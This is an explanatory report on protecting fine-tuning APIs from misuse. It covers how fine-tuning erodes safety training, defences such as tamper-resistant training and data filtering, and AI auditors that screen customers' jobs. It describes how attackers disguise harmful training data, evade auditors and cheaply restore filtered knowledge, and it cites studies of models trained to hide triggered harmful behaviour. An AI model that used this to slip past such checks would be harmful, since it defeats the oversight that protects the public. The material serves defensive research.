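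Another option is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both use such classifiers. They might narrow the knowledge gap Greenblatt describes, because they draw on what the copy itself has learned. However, the customer's training can change the activations. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A provider would need to check whether a classifier tuned on the original still works on each customer's copy, and retuning it for thousands of copies could be expensive.

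### From testers' hours to expected harm

Greenblatt's 5% is a supposition, but a company deciding whether to offer a service needs something it can measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the time that skilled testers need to get harmful answers past the safeguards. Its hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards and wants to show that the expected harm from one route to catastrophe stays below a threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that one of them spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

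Experts on the threat write a representative set of the harmful requests an attacker would need to make. Testers then try to get the information in any way they like. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer before safeguards were added). Plotting each tester's fulfilled requests against time spent gives a curve.

Testers who kept getting banned would spend little time looking for weaknesses, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team could not try.

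The next step, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts delay into risk. Let a be the expected number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for the assistant with its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing attackers down. If an attacker would put Q requests a day to the pre-mitigation model, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes a further E(r) days, then

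p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker thus reaches the same chance of success as with the pre-mitigation model, but later, and many will have given up by then.

In an invented example, an attacker needs 300 answers and can use ten a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unprotected model. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. There are 20 attempts a year. Half of the attackers persist for 30 days and a tenth for 90, and 5% of those who finish the work succeed. The safeguards therefore reduce expected successes from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. If 0.02 a year would have happened without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.08. The developer multiplies this by D and compares the result with its threshold.

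In actual measurements, testers have needed much less than 60 days to jailbreak models. The AI Security Institute needed about 40 times as much expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. Seven hours would hardly deter someone ready to spend weeks, although a novice would presumably need longer than an expert, and bans would add to the delay.

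Because someone may find a new weakness after release, testing continues while the model is in use, and the developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month if it is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary but show how to check it by simulating a deployment in which all safeguards suddenly fail. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to do harm even with an unrestricted model. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause a catastrophe within days, a one-month response would be too slow.

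Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Some of its assumptions are false, for example that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year and that each is independent of the others, but they think a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. Values that are too cautious would produce false alarms. They also concede that the argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause great harm. Greenblatt's calculation has the same weakness. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a simpler minimum standard, under which a model should have the defenses that are already common in the industry against readily available attacks. This standard is easier to apply, but a company that meets it still has no estimate of the remaining risk.

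### What a fine-tuning service would change

The example safety case is about an assistant that people prompt. A developer could extend it to a fine-tuning API, but would have to replace several parts.

Clymer and colleagues require that testers have at least as much access as attackers. On a fine-tuning service, testers would therefore have to upload their own data, get their jobs through the provider's screening, and then send the harmful requests to the fine-tuned models.

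Safeguards would probably also delay attackers differently when fine-tuning is available. Evading them by prompting may take some effort for every request, whereas much of the effort in fine-tuning goes into getting one harmful copy past the checks. Later requests then take little effort unless filters on the copy's traffic still work. In the invented example, suppose that obtaining such a copy takes ten days and nothing slows the attacker down afterwards. The work then takes 40 days instead of 90. If 40% of attackers persist that long, expected successes rise to 0.4 a year, not far below the 0.5 for a model with no safeguards.

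One claim in the safety case is that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by arguing that nobody likely to tamper with the training data would want to help novices build a weapon. But customers of a fine-tuning service routinely supply training data, and each receives a slightly different model that the testers have never seen. The developer would therefore need evidence about the full range of fine-tuned models that its checks allow.

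A fine-tuned model can also be more dangerous than the pre-mitigation model, because a customer's data can add knowledge. The scoring scale ends at "as helpful as the pre-mitigation response", and the simulation of failed safeguards assumes that attackers get nothing better than that model. The developer would therefore have to estimate p_pre from the most dangerous copy that its testers could train.

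Some changes would help the provider. Each ban could delay an attacker far longer than on an ordinary chat service, because a banned customer would need a new account, another training job and, under Greenblatt's corporate contracts, a new contract.

Safeguards are harder to repair when customers can fine-tune the model. The hypothetical developer updates its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to close newly discovered gaps. New classifiers can cover existing fine-tuned copies, but better refusal training for the original model doesn't change those copies, so the developer would have to test them again or withdraw them. However, it could suspend fine-tuning without taking the assistant offline, which should make the one-month promise easier to keep, as long as the suspension also covers the copies already in use.

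## Experiments on whether safety training survives fine-tuning

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that got a 5, the most harmful score.

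| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a hundred openly harmful examples raised the same measure from 1.8% to 91.8%, so ordinary data raised it less than a third as much. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in every case Qi and colleagues looked at. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, while extra passes over the data did not necessarily do so.

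Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals by accident can still help someone with bad intentions. If a company builds a public chatbot on its fine-tuned copy, everyone who uses the chatbot has access to a model with weakened refusals. Screening the company's data would not prevent this, because the data contains nothing harmful. Stanford HAI recommended telling customers that the original guardrails may not survive fine-tuning.

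Later experiments found the same problem in other models, and it was sometimes more severe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on only 100 harmless examples, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The model examined most closely had learned its refusals from a single research dataset, so it may have been more fragile than a commercial one. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar maximum, 87.12%, for models that take sound as input, but the researchers had specially selected the harmless recordings used for training. A typical customer's data would probably weaken safety less. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes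 tests of recent open models, which confirmed that harmless examples alone can compromise safety.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only closed model in these experiments, and it is more than three years old. The experiments leave little doubt that the effect is real and common, but a provider can't use them to predict how quickly a current frontier model would lose its refusals.

### Why refusals go before knowledge does

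Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens safety training. The model might simply forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful might conflict with its training to refuse. Researchers have since proposed more specific explanations, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several of them. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, so that a model which has learned to start answering keeps going. It may depend on a small part of the weights. Models may also revert toward what they learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, because safety training uses far less data. The amount of safety training lost may also depend on how closely the customer's data resembles the data used for safety training.

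Guo and colleagues tested another popular explanation, that refusal weakens because of a few unusual examples in the customer's data whose effect on the weights directly opposes it. They fine-tuned on the examples that conflicted most with refusal, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection, and all three did comparable damage. Conflicting examples can therefore cause the loss, but removing them from a customer's file would not prevent it.

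Guo and colleagues propose instead that the model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request i, they computed the gradient gᵢ, which gives the effect of small weight changes on the log-probability of a refusal. For a given part of the model, they then took

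sharpness = the largest value, over all directions v of length 1, of the average of (gᵢ · v)²

After training on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one component of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Since sharpness is a squared measure, a small weight change in the worst direction would shift the log-probability of a refusal about 3.3 times as much as before. Some of this rise could be a result of weaker refusals rather than a cause of them, because gradients of this kind tend to grow whenever a model gives refusals a lower probability.

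For more direct evidence, they measured at each layer how strongly the model leaned toward words of refusal or of compliance. In the fine-tuned model, the leaning toward refusal still grew through the layers, but the leaning toward compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. When they copied internal values from one version of the model into the other, the final layer had the most influence on whether refusal or compliance prevailed. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved its compliance with harmful requests without any change to the weights. The audio study likewise found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal while the model could still detect harm.

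If this account is right, refusals should be easy to restore, and Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples were often enough. This helps a provider whose honest customers have accidentally weakened the refusals in their copies of the model.

### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

A provider can add examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to every customer's training file. The model then learns to refuse such requests along with learning the customer's task. On a fine-tuning API, customers could not remove these examples and might never see them.

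Mixing safety examples into the training data looked very effective in early results. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model often responded safely to about 95% of toxic requests when about 5% of its training examples were refusals. However, that model had no refusal training to begin with. Qi and colleagues tried the same safety data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already had extensive safety training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate to 21.8%, adding 500 reduced it to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

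They also tested the method against deliberate misuse. When they mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is a large improvement, but it would not stop a patient attacker. If each rewording of a request had an independent 23% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once 93% of the time. Rewordings are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still too high to call the safeguard highly reliable.

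The choice of safety examples seems to matter more than their number. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports an average harmfulness score of 2.37 without safety data, 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen examples, and 1.19 with 150 chosen for the kind of refusal they showed and the range of harms they covered. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three open models on school mathematics and added safety examples from two collections. A few examples from the better collection made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe again, perhaps because the models had learned to recognize only the risks those examples covered. With the noisier collection, safety got worse as the share of safety data grew. A provider that applied one standard mix to every job could therefore make some models less safe and not notice unless it tested them.

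Mixing refusal examples into the training data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages made models less safe in Korean. Adding 47 refusal examples reduced the rate of harmful Korean answers, and including each example five times reduced it further, but the models then refused more harmless requests. The fivefold mix did not reduce quality on a summarization task. SafeGrad, an alternative that adjusts the training updates to protect refusals, lowered the rate of harmful Korean answers by 8.4 percentage points compared with plain fine-tuning, but the rate was still 4.4 points above the original model's. The researchers detected no increase in unnecessary refusals in English with SafeGrad.

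These figures probably overstate how well mixing works, because the 47 examples came from the same benchmark that the researchers used to measure safety. A classifier judged the answers without human review, and it may have given too much credit for the explicit refusal phrases that mixing teaches. Extra refusals would be a real problem for the biotechnology company, since a provider worried about pathogens would choose safety examples from biology.

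### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can try to make the original model hard to damage instead of repairing each copy. Tamper-resistant training does this by repeatedly simulating an attack while the model is still learning to refuse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes a version called PATCHER.

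PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful data and records how far each weight has moved. Call the original weights θ and the whole movement δ. In the second stage, the developer trains the original model on safe answers with the loss

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L measures how unlikely the model is to give the safe answers. The first term keeps the model safe after the simulated damage, and the second keeps it safe without any. The researchers set α to 0.5. Simulating a long attack is expensive, so they used each δ for up to 1,000 training steps before computing a new one, and they went through the two stages 15 times.

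They then fine-tuned the protected models on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. The table shows how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests from one benchmark after this fine-tuning. TAR is an older method that also simulates attacks in advance.

| Harmful data in the test | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
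| From a second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| From a third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did much better than ordinary safety training when the harmful data resembled what the developer had simulated. The difference almost disappeared on the third collection. An attacker chooses the data, so the last row is more relevant to deliberate misuse than the first. Protection also weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew. TAR left the models less safe than ordinary training did, so a developer can't assume that a method designed to resist tampering will help.

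The protection reduced usefulness only slightly in these tests, and protected models learned the mathematics about as well as unprotected ones. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the two stages running in parallel on more hardware. The developer does this training once per model, and safety training is a small part of the total cost of a frontier model. However, the researchers tested models with at most eight billion parameters, and none had previous safety training.

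Other results for such defenses have been discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM, another tamper-resistant safeguard, and found that simple, well-known techniques largely defeated SEAM and partly defeated TAR. Li and colleagues found that a defense built for one stage of the fine-tuning process rarely protects against attacks at another.

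PATCHER's designers had open-weight models in mind, but a provider could get more out of the method than a publisher of weights. Their analysis shows that the training signal becomes less accurate as the real attack runs for more steps than the simulated one. In their formula, an upper limit on the error contains a term proportional to

learning rate × (steps in the real attack − steps in the simulated attack)

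An attacker who has the weights chooses the learning rate and the number of steps. On a fine-tuning API, the provider can limit both, and could simulate attacks as long as the longest job it allows. In the experiments, protection was poor with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved more slowly after that. But the formula assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the simulation, so limiting the length of jobs would not solve the problem in the third row of the table.

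### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

Refusal training and tamper-resistant training both leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep it out from the start. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing by 33%, while their useful abilities remained. If guessing gives 25%, a model that would have scored 40% would score 35%, still 10 points above guessing.

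Filtering pretraining data holds up much better against fine-tuning than safeguards that developers add afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered the pretraining data of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Restoring the performance lost to filtering took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), whereas a few hundred steps can undo most safeguards added after pretraining.

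In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and several partners published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same approach in specialized biological models. The researchers used the ESM-2 design, which learns by guessing hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on versions without viral proteins. Because every filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart, they could measure what filtering removed and when fine-tuning had brought it back.

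Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. One test measured how well a model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest model size, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. The effect of filtering grew with size because larger models could have learned more from the missing data.

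The effect was also uneven across viral families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the loss of performance on viral sequences. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering, and filtering reduced its performance most where the unfiltered model had been strongest.

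Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. For the model with 650 million parameters, it cost about $15. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger than the largest would need roughly $5,000 to $8,000, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical novice. That is a long extrapolation from one kind of model, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They also estimate that someone with suitable data and skills could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

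Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, which probably made the effects of filtering look smaller. They measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for such models. Their cost estimates leave out the work of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but practical knowledge about weapons may be much harder to collect. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) presents the result as a warning about released weights, noting that some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing them.

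The same attack would be much more conspicuous through a fine-tuning API. A customer can remove refusals with a small file. One pass over 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. To restore missing knowledge, however, the customer has to supply it, so the provider would see a very large upload on the subject it had filtered out and could refuse the job. Partial recovery might need far less data. In the protein study, performance on some groups of viruses was back to normal at the first measurement. Customers can also put a document into a prompt without any training, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtered models can still use it.

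Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest customers. A vaccine developer would find the filtered protein models worse at the task it needs them for, and the obvious fix would be to fine-tune them. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which the AI developer trains a model to keep the dangerous knowledge in a small, separate set of parameters. It could then give trusted customers the complete model and everyone else a version without those parameters.

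### Limits on the training run

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the safety examples and train for as long as they like, so the only protection is whatever the developer built in before release. A provider that runs the training itself can add restrictions to every job. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the filtering study, similarly argues that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only when people use a model through channels the developer monitors.

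Another approach is to restrict which weights a fine-tuning job may change. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested this by freezing the layers of Llama-3.1-8B most closely tied to refusal, then fine-tuning the model on 100 examples of a legitimate task, some of them replaced with harmful ones. The original model refused 92–96% of harmful requests. With five harmful examples, the model with frozen layers learned the legitimate task and still refused 74–92%, compared with 0–10% when training could change every layer. With 15 harmful examples, refusals fell to 8–14% despite the freeze. Freezing would therefore help when a customer's data contains some harmful material by accident, such as unfiltered messages from the public, but it would not stop a customer who can choose how much harmful material to include.

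Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient training, and with ASAM, which steers training toward solutions that are less sensitive to small weight changes. Both reduced the early loss of refusals on small datasets but protected less as the amount of data grew. Since many commercial jobs are already parameter-efficient, customers may get some of this protection without anyone planning it.

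Providers can also set the learning rate, batch size and maximum length of a job. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. More freedom helps skilled customers, but it also lets careless ones choose the high learning rates and small batches that did the most damage to Llama-2's safety training. A limit on length mainly affects customers with large datasets, and small jobs can still weaken refusals because this takes so few examples. The limit is more useful for protecting a model trained on filtered data, because relearning what was filtered out takes a lot of training. It would have to apply to a customer's total training, since someone could otherwise fine-tune the same model repeatedly or divide the work among several accounts.

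## Experiments on detecting harmful fine-tuning jobs

Limits on the training run apply to honest and dishonest customers alike. To turn away only the dishonest ones, a provider has to identify their jobs. It can check the data a customer uploads, the fine-tuned model before release, and how the model is used afterward.

Checking the uploaded data takes the fewest resources, because the provider can reject a file before training on it. But examples that look harmless individually can still teach a model something harmful, so checking them one at a time has the fundamental limit that Davies and colleagues described. Testing the fine-tuned model measures the effect of the training, however the data looked, provided the test includes the right questions. Monitoring later use can catch harmful requests, but by then the customer can already use the model, and the monitor has to act before an answer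 reaches them.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) suggests that a simple data screen can do little to detect harmful fine-tuning jobs. The researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, on the datasets for eight such jobs. It flagged nothing in most of them. The two datasets with the most flags included material from an ordinary public dataset, and the tool flags 10.75% of that public dataset, including a passage that muses about death. In one of the two, it flagged none of the examples that made the fine-tuning harmful.

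### An AI agent that audits each job

Egler and colleagues built an auditor that examines both the training data and the fine-tuned model. The auditor is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without extra training. It can read examples from the customer's file or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model. It can also put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the replies, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt that benchmark to what it finds in the data, and write code. After about 20 steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. The provider decides which score is high enough to act on.

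The test set contained eight adversarial models, which reproduced published attacks, and five benign ones. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned all 13 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and the adversarial ones got past its defenses. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of the 160 adversarial audits in which the auditor detected the attack, at three false positive rates.

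| What the auditor could do | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the dataset and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark instead | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
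| Use all the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor's most useful single tool was the one for reading the dataset, but it did much better when it could follow up on what it had read. With all the tools, it detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on a job whose data contained no visible hint of the job's purpose.

Cost is unlikely to stop a provider from auditing fine-tuning jobs. An audit with only the dataset and the two models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. An audit with the full set of tools costs more.

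Claude Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, and a newer auditor would probably detect more. In a comparison using only the dataset and the two models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Sonnet 4. A stronger model can also be harder to use. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with weapons-related material and some of the disguised text. A provider could presumably exempt its own auditor from such safeguards, but an outside auditor would have to ask.

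### Why general safety tests miss some harmful copies

A benchmark measures only how a model responds to the requests it contains. If a customer has trained a copy to misbehave only under particular conditions, and no request in the benchmark meets them, the copy will look much like the original. Adding more requests of the same kind would not help. In tests by Egler and colleagues, several models looked fairly safe on the standard benchmark but were severely unsafe once the testers recreated the right conditions.

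The dataset helps because the fine-tuned model usually learned the condition from it. The auditor can read some examples, guess what a model might learn from them, and test the guess on both the original and fine-tuned models. If only the fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. When the auditor could adapt the benchmark in this way, the detection rate with no false positives rose from 1.9% to 45.3%.

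The release checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe are general tests of this kind. Nothing in their published descriptions suggests that either company tailors its questions to the customer's data.

An auditor that relies on the data can also fail if it can't understand the data or the data misleads it. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try such datasets. The researchers' own attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

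### How far to trust the 1%

The false positive rate comes from 100 audits of five benign models, so the 1% rate represents one false positive. A threshold strict enough to avoid it would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between almost zero and about 5%. The audits were 20 repetitions on each of the five models, so they provide little evidence about the false positive rate for other kinds of customers.

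Two of the benign models were fine-tuned on general instruction-and-answer datasets, one on Kashmiri text, one on insecure code written for teaching, and one on data linking proteins to diseases. The auditor gave the protein model high risk scores because it misclassified the data as false medical information. The biotechnology company's files would look a lot like that dataset, so the auditor could wrongly flag them too.

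There were reasons for some of the other high scores. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and Qi and colleagues had found that ordinary training data can weaken refusals. These customers meant no harm, but their copies may still have been less safe than the original. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model. Better auditors could therefore produce more false alarms, unless the provider sets a limit on how much less safe a copy may be than the original.

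Using a panel of auditors seems to improve detection. Ten auditors examine a job separately, and an eleventh reads their reports and investigates further before giving the final score. Using only the dataset and the two models, the panel detected 49.4% of the adversarial models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for one auditor. Each auditor costs around $1, so the panel would add perhaps a tenth to the price of an average job. "No false positives" means only that the panel flagged none of the same five benign models.

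### What happens after a flag

The value of a flag depends on how many jobs are harmful to begin with. Take an invented example in which a provider receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are harmful. An auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 6 of the 10, miss 4, and flag 100 harmless jobs. In general,

share of flags that are right = h × d ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

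where h is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Here it comes to 5.3%, so about one flag in twenty is right. The next table varies the assumptions, using the measured detection rate for each false positive rate.

| Harmful jobs among 10,000 (invented) | False positive rate | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
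|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1 | 1% | 0 or 1 | 100 | 0.6% |

If the provider rejected every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each dishonest one. Having a person review each flag makes more sense. At two hours per case, 106 flags would take one reviewer a little over five weeks, which is modest for 10,000 jobs. The work would be difficult, because the reviewer needs to know enough biology or computer security to judge the file, and someone who has just cleared 18 harmless jobs may be inclined to clear the next one too.

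Human review also matters for the harmful jobs that the auditor misses. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of passing, a dishonest customer who could submit a job three times would get it through at least once 82% of the time. Banning customers the first time they are caught would keep the figure at 43.8%, as long as they could not open new accounts. But a provider can hardly ban customers over a flag when 19 in 20 flags are wrong, so a person would have to confirm it first.

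False alarms would probably affect the same customers repeatedly. If the auditor flags protein data, a biotechnology company will have trouble with every job it submits, while a company that fine-tunes on restaurant reviews may never have any. An average false alarm rate of 1% could hide a rate close to 100% for a few specialists, who may be the customers with the most to gain from a powerful model.

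Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails its checks, and OpenAI tells customers which categories a fine-tuned model failed. Customers still lose the time they spent preparing data, and sometimes they can't tell what went wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, even though the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged none of it. Another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a dataset that passed OpenAI's tests and later failed them with the same settings. A reply says that OpenAI released an update to prevent this from happening again. These are customers' own accounts and don't show how common such rejections are.

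### Examining a copy without questioning it

Several studies from 2026 look for traces of harmful training in the fine-tuned copy's weights or activations. This approach might spare the provider from having to guess the conditions under which the copy misbehaves.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and measures how much the activations changed, excluding changes that mostly reflect writing style. Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful model above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a model with half a billion parameters, CANARY scored 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. A method that checked the model's answers for harm found nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

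In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested CANARY in other settings, where it did less well. It scored about 0.82 on one of the three other small models, and 0.82 to 0.86 with parameter-efficient training. On models with seven to eight billion parameters, it scored between 0.66 and 0.73, which is much too low for screening customers.

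Their own method, TRACE, uses only the weights. The provider first trains some reference models on harmful answers, some on refusals and some on ordinary tasks, and records how each kind of training moves the weights. It then describes the change in a customer's copy as a mixture:

change ≈ a × (average harmful change) + b × (average harmless change)

with a and b not below zero. The score is a ÷ (a + b), so it rises as the copy's change looks more like the harmful references. Four to eight reference models of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen.

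Bao and colleagues' most convincing test used pairs of models trained on the same harmful requests, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE told them apart with an AUROC of 0.988. It therefore responds to what the customer teaches the model to do and not just to alarming subject matter, which is important for the biotechnology company. TRACE scored 0.9998 on data from new sources but only 0.911 on data from the same sources as its references. One would expect the reverse, so some test sets were probably easier than others. The harmful training data was also openly harmful, and a simple screen might have caught much of it. TRACE works well on these easier cases, but a provider would also need to test it on disguised harmful jobs.

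Other methods find only some kinds of tampering. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, finds that safety training leaves a measurable pattern in a model's activations. Different ways of removing this training alter the pattern differently, and the method detects only some of them. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tries to identify the type of task on which someone has corrupted a model's answers. Among models whose parameters had all been changed by training, it was right about 15 of the 16 that were successfully corrupted and raised no false alarms on 18 clean ones. With only 18 clean models, however, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 15%.

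In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviors, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained one small add-on that made each model describe its behavior. A provider can attach the same add-on to a customer's fine-tuned copy and ask what behavior it has learned. On nine models covertly trained to answer harmful requests, the five best guesses included the true behavior in 57.8% of runs. For seven of the nine models, they included it in at least one run.

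This figure and the 56.2% that Egler and colleagues reported are very close but measure different things. The add-on had five guesses per run, and its false positive rate was not fixed. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is high, because the add-on tends to report habits from its own training that the model being examined doesn't have. Its reports could still give a human or AI auditor something to investigate. On one benchmark, an AI investigator identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

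*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models that each hide one of 14 concerning behaviors. Because every model hides something, the benchmark can measure how often an investigator finds a hidden behavior but not how often they would accuse a clean model. Success also varied greatly with how the models were trained, and behaviors were harder to uncover when models learned them from demonstrations than from documents describing them. A detection rate measured on one kind of training may therefore be too optimistic for another.

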